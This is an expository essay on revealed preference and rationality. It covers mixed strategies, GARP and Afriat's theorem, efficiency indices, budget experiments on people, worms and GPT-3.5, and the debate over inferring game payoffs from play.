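# Defining rational agency by observed choice: revealed preference and the problem of mixed strategies

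## Choice, utility and mixed strategies

Economists and decision theorists generally call an agent rational when it chooses the available option that it ranks highest. Observers can see the choice but not the ranking, which raises the question of whether they can tell from behaviour alone if an agent is rational.

A behavioural definition of rationality refers only to what the agent does, not to its reasons or mental states. One such definition imagines an idealised outside modeller who knows the agent's aims, options and information and chooses the best strategy for it without error. Under this definition, the agent is rational if it does what the modeller would choose.

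This works well enough when the modeller would choose a single act. If the best choice is to take an umbrella, the observer checks whether the agent took one. But sometimes the modeller's best choice is a mixed strategy, a random choice with set probabilities, such as Heads one time in three. The agent still performs only one act, its realised act, which is not a probability distribution. It is then unclear what "doing what the modeller would choose" means, and the phrase can be made precise in more than one way.

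### Preference and utility

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe an agent's preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or finds them equally desirable. The answers form a preference relation if they are complete, meaning that every pair has an answer, and transitive, meaning that someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, also likes tea at least as much as water. People often violate transitivity. When Osborne and Rubinstein asked 36 such questions about holiday packages online, only 15% of roughly 1,300 respondents gave answers with no violations.

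A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so the tea drinker's ranking of tea, coffee and water can be represented by 3, 2 and 1 or by 7,000, 12 and minus a million.

Theorists disagree about what utility numbers describe. Osborne and Rubinstein treat a preference as a mental attitude that exists apart from any choice, so a person can have preferences about the weather. The rival approach, revealed preference, identifies preferences with an agent's choices or infers them from those choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* traces it to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to redefine utility as a purely technical concept, free of speculative psychology. On this view, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make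 more probable. This makes "agents maximise their utility" true by definition. Samuelson's followers accept this circularity deliberately because they want the theory to cover bees, bears, firms and countries as well as people.

The circle does not make every pattern of behaviour rational. Observed choices are rationalisable if some utility function, of the kind under test, would have produced them. Suppose an agent takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *a* whenever it is on offer. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* accounts for all of this. If the agent takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, no ranking can. Osborne and Rubinstein count 24 possible ways of choosing from the various subsets of three options, of which only six are rationalisable. (For purchases at changing prices, the corresponding test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP.)

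The count of six depends on Osborne and Rubinstein's requirement that the chosen option be the *only* best one. If being one of the best were enough, every pattern of choice would count as maximising, because the agent could be indifferent between all the options.

Whether choices look rational also depends on what the observer takes the options to be. Osborne and Rubinstein borrow an example from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, in which a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant picks salmon at $2.50 over steak at $4.00. The waiter then says that snails and frog's legs are also on the menu. The diner detests both, but switches to steak. An observer who knew only the names of the dishes would call the diner irrational, because no ranking of the four fits both choices. But a kitchen that serves snails is probably a good one, so the diner now expects a better steak. If "good steak" and "doubtful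 steak" count as separate options, the choices are consistent.

### Expected utility

Many choices are between gambles, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine them. Someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* might or might not prefer *b* for certain to an even chance of *a* or *c*. The usual remedy, which von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out in 1944, is to give each outcome a number whose size matters as well as its order, and to rank gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability.

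In an example from *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004), two sets of utilities rank the outcomes *a*, *b* and *c* in the same order but imply very different attitudes to risk. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the agent chooses *b* for certain over any gamble between *a* and *c* that gives *a* a probability below 9/10. With utilities of 10, 1 and 0, the agent chooses the gamble once *a*'s probability exceeds 1/10.

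Osborne and Rubinstein prove that an agent ranks gambles over a finite set of prizes in this way exactly when its preferences satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks one prize between two others, it likes some gamble between those two as much as the middle prize. Independence requires that if the agent replaces one prize in a gamble with something it likes better, it likes the whole gamble better too.

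Real people often violate independence. Osborne and Rubinstein asked 7,932 students to choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and also between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The first pair is the second with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so an expected-utility maximiser with a strict preference must choose the same prize both times. Yet 44% took the $4,000 gamble in the first pair and the certain $3,000 in the second. Osborne and Rubinstein say they would make the same choices as this 44% and see nothing wrong with them, so it is at least disputable whether failing to fit expected utility is a sign of irrationality. Game theorists still nearly always assume expected utility, and the payoffs below are utilities in this sense, not sums of money.

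### Strategies, equilibrium and security

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a game consists of two or more players, a set of pure strategies for each, and their payoffs. A pure strategy specifies what a player does whenever she has to choose. In chess it would be a plan covering every position, while in a game with one simultaneous move it is a single act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that shows why a player might want something other than a pure strategy. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges: a safe one, one under falling rocks, and one full of cobras. An armed pursuer waits at one of the bridges on the far side. If the fugitive chooses the safe bridge because it is safe, the pursuer can work that out and wait there. If the fugitive chooses the rocks to avoid her, she can work that out too, and the same goes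 for the cobras. An equally clever pursuer can repeat any reasoning that leads the fugitive to a definite bridge.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its support is the set of acts to which it gives positive probability. If a fugitive divides all the probability between the safe bridge and the bridge with the rocks, those two bridges are the support of the fugitive's strategy. A pure strategy is the special case in which one act has probability 1.

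Game theorists mean different things by a mixed strategy. Osborne describes two readings. Either each player randomises, or each player always takes the same action but different members of a large population take different actions. Whenever players meet at random, the chance of each action is the same on both readings. Osborne and Rubinstein work only with the population reading, on which no individual has to randomise. Rubinstein (1991) argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that the conventional interpretation of the word "strategy" is itself inconsistent with the way game theorists apply it, and that this often causes confusion.

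A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. If two friends want to meet at one of a stadium's three gates and do not care which, both going to the yellow gate is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the blue one. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. But every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player shows Heads with probability one half.

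A strategy's security level is the expected payoff it guarantees whatever the opponent does. Suppose a concert-goer gets a payoff of 2 from hearing Bach with a friend, 1 from hearing Stravinsky with the friend, 0.5 from hearing Bach alone and 0 from hearing Stravinsky alone. The security level is 0.5 for choosing Bach and 0 for choosing Stravinsky.

A strategy's security level holds even if the opponent knows the strategy. If the strategy is mixed, the opponent knows the probabilities but not how the coin will fall. According to *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical view players mix to conceal their choices. In a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses, a player's equilibrium strategy also has the highest security level available to her.

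### The Heads and Tails game

Two players, Row and Column, each choose Heads or Tails without seeing the other's choice. Row receives 3 if both play Heads, 1 if both play Tails, and −1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, so Column's payoff is always Row's with the sign reversed. These are Row's payoffs:

| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Heads** | 3 | −1 |
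| **Row plays Tails** | −1 | 1 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. When the choices match, Column would do better to switch, and when they differ, Row would.

To find the mixed equilibrium, let *q* be the probability that Column plays Heads. Row's expected payoffs are then:

- from Heads, 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1
- from Tails, −*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q*

If *q* is above 1/3, Heads gives Row a higher expected payoff than Tails, so Row plays Heads for certain. Column's best reply is then Tails for certain, which makes *q* zero and contradicts the assumption. If *q* is below 1/3, Row plays Tails for certain and Column's best reply is Heads for certain, which makes *q* equal to 1 and again contradicts the assumption. That leaves *q* = 1/3, where Heads and Tails give Row the same expected payoff.

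Row's probabilities follow in the same way. Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Heads. Column expects to lose 4*p* − 1 by playing Heads and 1 − 2*p* by playing Tails. Column is willing to mix only if these losses are equal, which again gives *p* = 1/3. So in the only equilibrium, both players play Heads with probability 1/3 and Tails with probability 2/3.

Putting *q* = 1/3 into either of Row's formulas gives an expected payoff of 1/3, which is the value of the game to Row. Both players choose Heads with probability 1/9, both choose Tails with probability 4/9, and they differ with probability 4/9, so Row again expects 3/9 + 4/9 − 4/9 = 1/3.

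Row seldom plays Heads, even though it offers a chance at the prize of 3, because Column knows about the prize too. If Row played Heads more than a third of the time, Column would do better by always playing Tails, and Row would never get the 3.

The security levels make the same point. A Column who knew *p* would choose whichever act cost less, leaving Row with the smaller of 4*p* − 1 and 1 − 2*p*:

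| Row's probability of Heads | Payoff if Column plays Heads | Payoff if Column plays Tails | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always Tails) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (always Heads) | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Row can guarantee only −1 with either pure strategy, but 1/3 with the equilibrium mixture. No strategy guarantees Row more, because Column can hold Row to 1/3 by playing Heads a third of the time.

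Now suppose Column plays Heads a third of the time. Heads earns Row 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, and Tails earns Row 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Any mixture earns a weighted average of the two, which is also 1/3, so Row is indifferent between Heads, Tails and every mixture of them.

Osborne shows that the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the acts in it. If one act in the support had a lower expected payoff than another, the player would do better to drop it. So in any mixed equilibrium of a game with finitely many acts, every act in a player's support has the same expected payoff, and no act outside the support has a higher one. Acts outside the support can be worse. In one of Osborne's examples, a player's equilibrium strategy uses two of her three acts. Those two each have an expected payoff of 5/3, while the third has an expected payoff of 4/3.

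A genuine mixture is therefore never the unique best reply to the opponent's strategy. Osborne concludes that a player in a mixed equilibrium has no positive incentive to choose her equilibrium strategy, but no reason to avoid it either. He also warns against supposing that players choose their probabilities to keep the opponent indifferent. The probabilities are the ones at which neither player has a reason to change. If Column keeps to the equilibrium, Row does as well on average by always playing Heads as by randomising correctly. Row does worse only if Column notices and switches to Tails, which lowers Row's payoff from 1/3 to −1.

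## Rationality as consistency in choices from budgets

The most successful behavioural definition of rationality comes from the study of consumers. An observer records what someone buys at several sets of prices, and counts the buyer as rational if the purchases are rationalisable. The observer needs only prices and quantities to check this.

### From Samuelson to Varian

Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938, shortly after Hicks and Allen had rebuilt demand theory on preference orderings, without measurable utility, as Hammond recounts in *Rationality in Economics*. Samuelson's condition for consistency, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, compares two purchases at a time. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she can afford another, she must not buy the other when she can afford the first.

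According to Hammond, Samuelson overlooked some difficulties that arise with three or more goods. Suppose a shopper has $2 a day to spend on fruit, and prices change from day to day:

| | Apple | Pear | Plum | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | $2 | $1 | $3 | an apple |
| **Tuesday** | $3 | $2 | $1 | a pear |
| **Wednesday** | $1 | $3 | $2 | a plum |

On Monday she bought an apple when she could have bought a pear and kept a dollar, so she apparently prefers an apple to a pear. By the same reasoning, she apparently prefers a pear to a plum, given Tuesday's purchase, and a plum to an apple, given Wednesday's. No two of these purchases conflict, because the third fruit is too expensive each day. But the three preferences together form a cycle, so no ranking of the fruits fits all three purchases.

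In 1950, Houthakker dealt with such cases by proposing a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length. Samuelson's axiom is enough when there are only two goods, because a shopper whose choices form a longer cycle must then also have made two purchases that conflict with each other (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

This early work concerned demand functions, which specify what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. No observer has that much information. In 1967 Afriat devised a test for a finite list of purchases, and in 1982 Varian restated Afriat's condition as the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), the form economists now use.

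### GARP and Afriat's theorem

A shopper reveals a preference for bundle *x* over bundle *y* if she buys *x* at prices where *y* would have cost no more. The preference is strict if *y* would have cost less, because she could have bought *y* and spent the change on something extra. GARP forbids a chain of purchases in which she reveals a preference for each bundle over the next and a strict preference for the last over the first.

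Unlike Houthakker's axiom, GARP allows for ties. If two bundles cost the same and a shopper buys one this week and the other next week at unchanged prices, she satisfies GARP, since she may like them equally.

Here is a shopper who violates it. She has $10 a week for apples and pears:

| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1: apples $1, pears $2** | $10 | $8 | 2 apples and 4 pears |
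| **Week 2: apples $2, pears $1** | $8 | $10 | 4 apples and 2 pears |

Each week she could have bought the other week's bundle for $8, so she has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other.

Afriat's theorem is that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises it. "Concave" means, roughly, that extra units never add more utility than earlier ones did. "Strictly increasing" means that more is better. Without some condition of this kind, indifference between all bundles would again rationalise any set of purchases.

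One half of the theorem is easy. If a shopper maximises an increasing utility function, every revealed preference is a comparison of utilities, and a forbidden chain would make the utility of the first bundle greater than itself. The harder half is to construct a utility function from the purchases alone. Dziewulski and colleagues look for two numbers for each purchase *t*: a utility level *u*ₜ, and a positive number λₜ that can be read as the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, these numbers must satisfy

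*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at prices *t* − cost of bundle *t* at prices *t*).

These are the Afriat inequalities. If bundle *s* cost more than bundle *t*, it can be better by at most the value of the extra money, and if it cost less, it must be worse by at least the value of the money saved. Echenique's survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes this as fitting the data to the first-order conditions for an optimum, under which no small change in spending would help.

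For the shopper above, the inequalities are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now suppose she had bought 6 apples and 2 pears in week 1, which also cost $10. That bundle costs $14 in week 2, so she could not have afforded it then, and the second inequality becomes *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 4λ₂. The numbers *u*₁ = 0, *u*₂ = −2 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both inequalities. They yield a utility function directly. The utility of *a* apples and *b* pears is the smaller of

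- *a* + 2*b* − 10
- 2*a* + *b* − 12

In week 1 she can spend at most $10, so the first expression cannot exceed 0, and her purchase has a utility of 0. In week 2 the second expression cannot exceed −2, and her purchase has a utility of −2. Each purchase therefore has the highest utility possible within that week's budget.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that such numbers exist whenever the purchases satisfy GARP. Leaving exact ties aside, a list of purchases without cycles must contain a bottom purchase, meaning that every other bundle on the list cost more than the chosen one at the prices of that purchase. Suppose suitable numbers exist for all the other purchases. Then one can give the bottom bundle a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities at the other purchases' prices, and a λ large enough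 to satisfy those at its own prices. Adding purchases one at a time extends the numbers to the whole list.

A computer can check the theorem's inequalities quickly by linear programming. The constructed utility function is always concave, so no finite list of purchases at fixed prices can show that a consumer is maximising a non-concave utility function.

### The efficiency index

Purchase data very often violate GARP, and a pass-or-fail test does not show how severe the violations are. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of severity, the critical cost-efficiency index. For a given number *e* between 0 and 1, a preference counts as revealed only if the rejected bundle would have cost at most *e* times what the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the purchases pass the test.

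Each week the inconsistent shopper spent $10 and rejected a bundle costing $8. If *e* is above 0.8, both of her preferences count as strict and contradict each other. If *e* is exactly 0.8, the rejected bundles cost the full $8 permitted, so both comparisons are ties, which GARP allows. Her index is therefore 0.8, the largest value of *e* at which her choices satisfy GARP. Some increasing utility function ranks each of her purchases at least as high as everything that cost up to 80% of what she spent, so on this reading she wasted up to a fifth of her money.

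The index can miss a violation. Suppose someone spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears at week 1 prices, and $14 on 6 apples and 2 pears at week 2 prices. The second bundle would have cost exactly $10 in week 1, and the first would have cost only $8 in week 2, which violates GARP. But if *e* is even slightly below 1, the week 1 comparison no longer counts and the violation disappears, so the index is 1. Andrews (2026) proves in *Revealed Rationality* that an experimenter can avoid this problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, since exact ties then have probability zero.

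Another measure of inconsistency is how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. The inconsistent shopper pays $10 for each of her two bundles, and each costs $8 in the other week, so a trader who bought both at $8 and sold them to her at $10 would make $4 in total. Measures of this kind are positive exactly when GARP fails, but Andrews points out that they can jump when the purchases change only slightly.

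### What passing shows

If a shopper passes the test, some utility function fits her purchases, and usually others do too. For the consistent shopper, *u*₂ = −4 works as well as −2, and changes the second expression to 2*a* + *b* − 14. The original function ranks 5 apples and 3 pears above 10 apples, while the new one ranks them below. Her purchases don't show which function is right. More generally, *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) includes the result that if a shopper has not revealed a preference for one bundle over another, either directly or through a chain, some preference that fits all her purchases ranks the second above the first.

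*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives conditions under which an experimenter who asks a subject to choose between enough pairs of options will get arbitrarily close to the subject's true preference. This assumes that the subject has a fixed preference.

Passing GARP also doesn't show that a person's aims are good. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states of the world. One asset costs $2 and pays $1 in the first state, and another costs $1 and pays $1 in the second. An investor with $2 buys one unit of the first asset, which gives her an even chance of $1. She could have bought two units of the second and had an even chance of $2. Her choice still passes GARP, because a single purchase cannot violate it. To rule out her choice, an observer has to allow only utility functions that rank a gamble higher when it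 offers better prizes at the same odds.

Hammond objects that this definition gives revealed preference theorists a much weaker concept of rationality than earlier economists had, since almost any ordering is acceptable as long as behaviour fits it. He argues that true rationality must restrict what it is reasonable to maximise, and in particular that "one should not minimize what it is rational to maximize".

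He is also unsure that consistency is necessary. The usual argument is that someone who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* will pay a little for each exchange until their money is gone. Hammond replies that this works only if the payments do not shrink towards zero. Even then, the argument concerns choices between pairs and does not explain why choices from larger sets should follow the same preferences. This seems right, though a shopper who could have bought the same two bundles for less still looks careless without further explanation.

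Passing does not require reasoning either. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports a budget experiment on a worm with 302 neurons. The researchers held each worm at the border between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, and counted how often its throat contracted in each. The contractions served as money. Making a stream denser lowered the price of that food, because the worm swallowed more bacteria per contraction. The worms' choices satisfied GARP.

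Katzen and colleagues call consistency in choices from budgets "technical rationality" and distinguish it from "psychological rationality", which is reasoning logically. Neither requires the other. Samuelson's followers consider this independence an advantage, but to anyone who thinks that rational agents act for reasons, it suggests that the definition describes something other than rational agency.

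### How often random choices pass

Passing the GARP test is weak evidence of rationality if almost any behaviour would pass. In the apples and pears example, a shopper violates GARP only if her week 1 bundle would have cost less than $10 in week 2 and her week 2 bundle would have cost less than $10 in week 1. On each budget line, a third of the possible bundles meet the condition for that week. Someone who picked a point at random on each line would therefore have a 1/9 chance of failing and an 8/9 chance of passing.

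*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) reports a pass rate of about 82% for a different pair of budgets, so two purchases are poor evidence of rationality.

Bronars proposed in 1987 what has become a standard check on a test's power, its ability to catch inconsistent behaviour. The experimenter simulates people who choose uniformly at random along each budget line and counts how many violate GARP. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied this check to an experiment with 25 budgets. They found that 99.9% of the simulated choosers failed, so a high score in that experiment is informative.

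Chen and colleagues recruited 347 people from a representative US sample. In each round of the standard task, a participant divided 100 points between two goods at changing prices. In different parts of the experiment, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The average efficiency index ranged from 0.963 for food to 0.985 for money over time. Chen and colleagues also collected earlier human studies, in which the index ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.918. So people are not perfectly consistent, but those in this experiment were far more consistent than random choosers.

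Crawford and Tian prove that, for any fixed number of observations, GARP becomes a less demanding test of consistency as the number of goods grows. The share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying.

This is because every cycle includes at least one bundle that the shopper could also have afforded at prices that were higher on average than the ones she paid. This is possible only if she concentrated her spending on goods that were cheap at those other prices. That is common with two goods, but it seldom happens when someone spreads money at random over dozens.

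The effect is large at realistic numbers of goods and observations. Crawford and Tian simulated prices that varied as much as those in the grocery records of 2,100 Denver households. With ten observations, over 90% of random choosers passed the consistency test once there were nine goods, and over 95% once there were eleven. Even with 50 observations, 95% passed when there were 20 goods.

Stronger hypotheses restore some of the test's power. With 24 goods and ten observations, nearly every random chooser passed. When passing also required consistent preferences within each of six groups of four goods, at most 7% did. But a shopper might then fail only because they group the goods differently.

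### Budget tests on language models

Chen and colleagues ran the same experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, with 100 simulated participants for each kind of good. They also tried two variants. In one they restated prices as the number of points per unit instead of units per point, which left the budgets unchanged. In the other they offered eleven bundles from each budget line instead of the whole line. These are the average efficiency indices:

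| | Risk | Time | Self and stranger | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People, standard task** | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| **GPT-3.5, standard task** | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| **GPT-3.5, prices restated** | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| **GPT-3.5, eleven bundles** | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The model outscored people on the standard task but did much worse when the presentation changed. People's scores also fell in some of the variants, but by less. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, made little difference to the scores, at least among valid answers. Evidently, choices can be somewhat random and still score highly.

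GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but later work has found a similar sensitivity to presentation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models were coherent about economic content but were affected by features that should make no economic difference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and what the choice is about. The survey also raises the question of how the theory applies to these tests, since it concerns a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, whereas the tests treat a prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle.

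Andrews proposes using such tests routinely to evaluate and train models. A developer could generate budgets automatically, ask a model to choose, and penalise it according to how far its efficiency index falls below 1. This requires no human ratings or correct answers. Because GARP is necessary and sufficient for utility maximisation, a model that satisfies it has passed every test of utility maximisation that those choices allow. To deal with the sensitivity to wording, Andrews suggests describing the same problem in several ways and counting inconsistencies between the answers.

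He expects GARP to be a more demanding test in settings richer than Chen and colleagues' two goods and 25 budgets, since models can answer far more questions than people can. Crawford and Tian's theorem suggests adding budgets rather than goods, because more goods would weaken the test.

Andrews also reviews the evidence so far, which is mixed. He reports that models in Wen (2025) satisfied GARP much less well when given a specialist role, such as "economist". Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but far fewer when models used more reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfied those axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) have since found substantial incoherence under stress tests, so Andrews regards the strength of Mazeika's result as contested. He also accepts that coherence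 is not enough, since a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### Choices that an agent leaves to chance

Afriat's theorem treats each purchase as the best bundle available or one of several equally good ones. Chambers and colleagues describe the classical theory as one in which the subject has a preference and always follows it. They also analyse a model in which the subject sometimes errs but picks the better of two options more than half the time. Neither model is meant for an agent that varies its choices on purpose.

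A shopper who tosses a coin between equally good bundles still satisfies GARP, provided that no affordable bundle is better, her utility function is increasing and the goods are divisible. Whichever way the coin lands, every bundle she buys maximises the same utility function within her budget.

With indivisible goods she may not. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who likes two goods equally and can buy only whole units. Say she has $3. When an apple costs $3 and a pear $2, she takes the apple, and when the prices are reversed she takes the pear. One piece of fruit is all she can afford either way, so both choices are the best available. Yet each time she rejected a cheaper fruit that she had chosen or would choose on the other occasion, which violates GARP. Her only fault is failing to save a dollar for which she has no use. (If she could spend the dollar on some divisible good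 that she wanted, she would not make these choices.)

A more serious problem arises when randomising is itself part of what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the $10 shopper is a father with two children, Ann and Ben. Each week he tosses a fair coin to decide whose taste to follow:

| | Ann's choice | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Week 1: apples $1, pears $2** | 2 apples and 4 pears | 6 apples and 2 pears |
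| **Week 2: apples $2, pears $1** | 2 apples and 6 pears | 4 apples and 2 pears |

Ann's and Ben's choices each satisfy GARP. But if Ann wins the first toss and Ben the second, which happens one time in four, the father makes the same purchases as the inconsistent shopper, with an efficiency index of 0.8. Over ten weeks, five at each set of prices, he violates GARP unless Ben wins all five tosses at the first prices or Ann wins all five at the second. The probability of a violation is (31/32)², or about 94%.

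*The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, which reports an experiment with milk and cookies, claims that people who violate GARP from moment to moment cannot be pursuing any single or stable goal. The father is a counterexample if fairness between his children counts as a goal, since he pursues it in the same way every week. An observer who saw the coin could easily explain his purchases, but one who saw only the shopping would group him with Bronars's simulated choosers, who also randomise and whose failures are the standard evidence that a test works.

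## Whether play in a game can reveal what players want

A shopper's choice alone determines what she takes home, but a player in a game chooses only an act, and the outcome also depends on what the other players do. Some theorists nevertheless extend revealed preference to games and treat a player's payoffs as a summary of choices. If this works, an observer could judge whether players are rational without asking what they want or believe.

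### Payoffs as records of choice

The game theorist Ken Binmore has defended this view since his book *Playing Fair* (1994), mainly with the Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) gives the following version, in which Adam and Eve each choose Dove or Hawk. Adam's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
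|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays Dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Adam plays Hawk** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Adam gets a higher payoff from Hawk than from Dove, whatever Eve does, and the same is true for Eve. So both play Hawk and get 2, although each would get 3 if both played Dove. Binmore attributes the long dispute over whether this is rational to a simple misunderstanding about payoffs.

On Binmore's account, a theorist works out Adam's payoffs by asking what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove, and what he would do if he knew that she had chosen Hawk. If Adam would choose Hawk in both cases, the theorist gives him a larger number for Hawk than for Dove in each column. The theorist assigns Hawk the higher utility because Adam would choose it, so it is a mistake to say that Adam chooses Hawk because its utility is higher. Binmore calls this mistake the "causal utility fallacy".

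Binmore concludes that Adam must play Hawk. Adam's answers show that he would choose Hawk whatever he knew about Eve's choice, so if he is consistent he will also choose it when he has to guess. If he plays Dove, the theorist assigned the wrong payoffs and the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Binmore sensibly distinguishes modelling a game, which includes settling its payoffs, from analysing it. If Adam sympathises with Eve, the theorist should include that sympathy in the payoffs, and critics should not bring it up again during the analysis. In *Philosophy of Game Theory*, Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen (2010) call it one of the subject's most important principles that payoffs cover everything that may affect a player's choice except beliefs.

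Lehtinen accepts the principle and agrees that Adam should play Hawk. If Eve plays Dove with probability *p*, Adam expects 2*p* + 2 from Hawk and 2*p* + 1 from Dove, so Hawk is better by 1 whatever *p* is. But this argument takes the payoffs as given, and Lehtinen denies that anyone could have inferred them from Adam's play.

### What players never get to choose

One of Lehtinen's two objections is that observers see only equilibrium play. If game theorists are right about the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose Hawk, and the other three outcomes never occur. Observers therefore can't learn from Adam's play how he ranks those three outcomes.

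This objection depends on people playing equilibria, and often they don't. Binmore himself mentions that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. But such cases don't help an observer much, because when a subject cooperates, either the payoffs are wrong, the subject is irrational, or the theorist's account of rational play is mistaken. An experimenter who uses play to measure payoffs must assume that the subjects are playing rationally, so the same play cannot test whether they are.

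Lehtinen's other objection seems stronger. Players never choose among all the outcomes, because each controls only their own act. Lehtinen gives an example in which player 1 moves left or right and player 2 then chooses between two outcomes:

| Player 1's move | Player 2's options (player 1's payoff first) |
|---|---|
| **Left** | 2, 4 or 0, 3 |
| **Right** | 3, 2 or 0, 3 |

If player 1 moves right, player 2 will take her 3 and leave him with nothing. So he moves left and gets 2. An observer who thought he had chosen his favourite outcome would wrongly conclude that he prefers the outcome that gives him 2 to the one that gives him 3.

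In some cases a player could not make the relevant choice even outside the game. Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and she decides whether to accept. Darcy would rather be accepted than refused, but he can never choose between the two because accepting has to be Elizabeth's choice.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, make a similar point about coordination. Two players each choose *a* or *b*. Both prefer matching on *a* to matching on *b*, and either match to a mismatch. Player 1's choices can reveal that she prefers matching to mismatching, whichever act the other player takes. Matching on *b* is called the worse equilibrium only because the players prefer matching on *a*, but player 1's choices cannot reveal that she has this preference, since moving from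 one match to the other would require changing the other player's act as well as her own.

The same is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Adam's payoffs were all 3 lower when Eve plays Dove, so that he got 0 from Dove and 1 from Hawk. He would still play Hawk whatever she did, and would give the same answers to both of Binmore's questions. But he would now prefer both playing Hawk, which gives him 2, to both playing Dove, which gives him 0. The game is a dilemma because both players prefer mutual Dove to mutual Hawk, and neither player's choices can reveal this preference.

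### Separate choices outside the game

Binmore can reply that he meant payoffs to be inferred from one-person decisions, not from play in the game. In both of his questions, Eve has already moved and Adam knows what she did. The theorist then uses the payoffs from those decisions to analyse the game.

Lehtinen replies that this changes the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Adam does not know what Eve has done, so he chooses between two gambles. Hawk gives him 4 or 2, and Dove gives him 3 or 1. If a theorist may replace this choice with others that Adam does not face, the theorist could also ask whether he would rather have both play Dove or both play Hawk. He would choose both playing Dove, but nobody thinks this settles how he should play.

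Lehtinen allows that payoffs describe hypothetical choices, but denies that those choices already determine what Adam does in the game. To derive play from payoffs, a theorist still needs a principle of rational choice, such as never choosing an act that is worse than another whatever the other player does. That principle is so compelling that it is easy to overlook.

This problem is harder to overlook in the Heads and Tails game. If Row knew whether Column had played Heads or Tails, Row would play the same. Binmore's two questions therefore have different answers, and those answers don't settle what Row should do without knowing Column's act.

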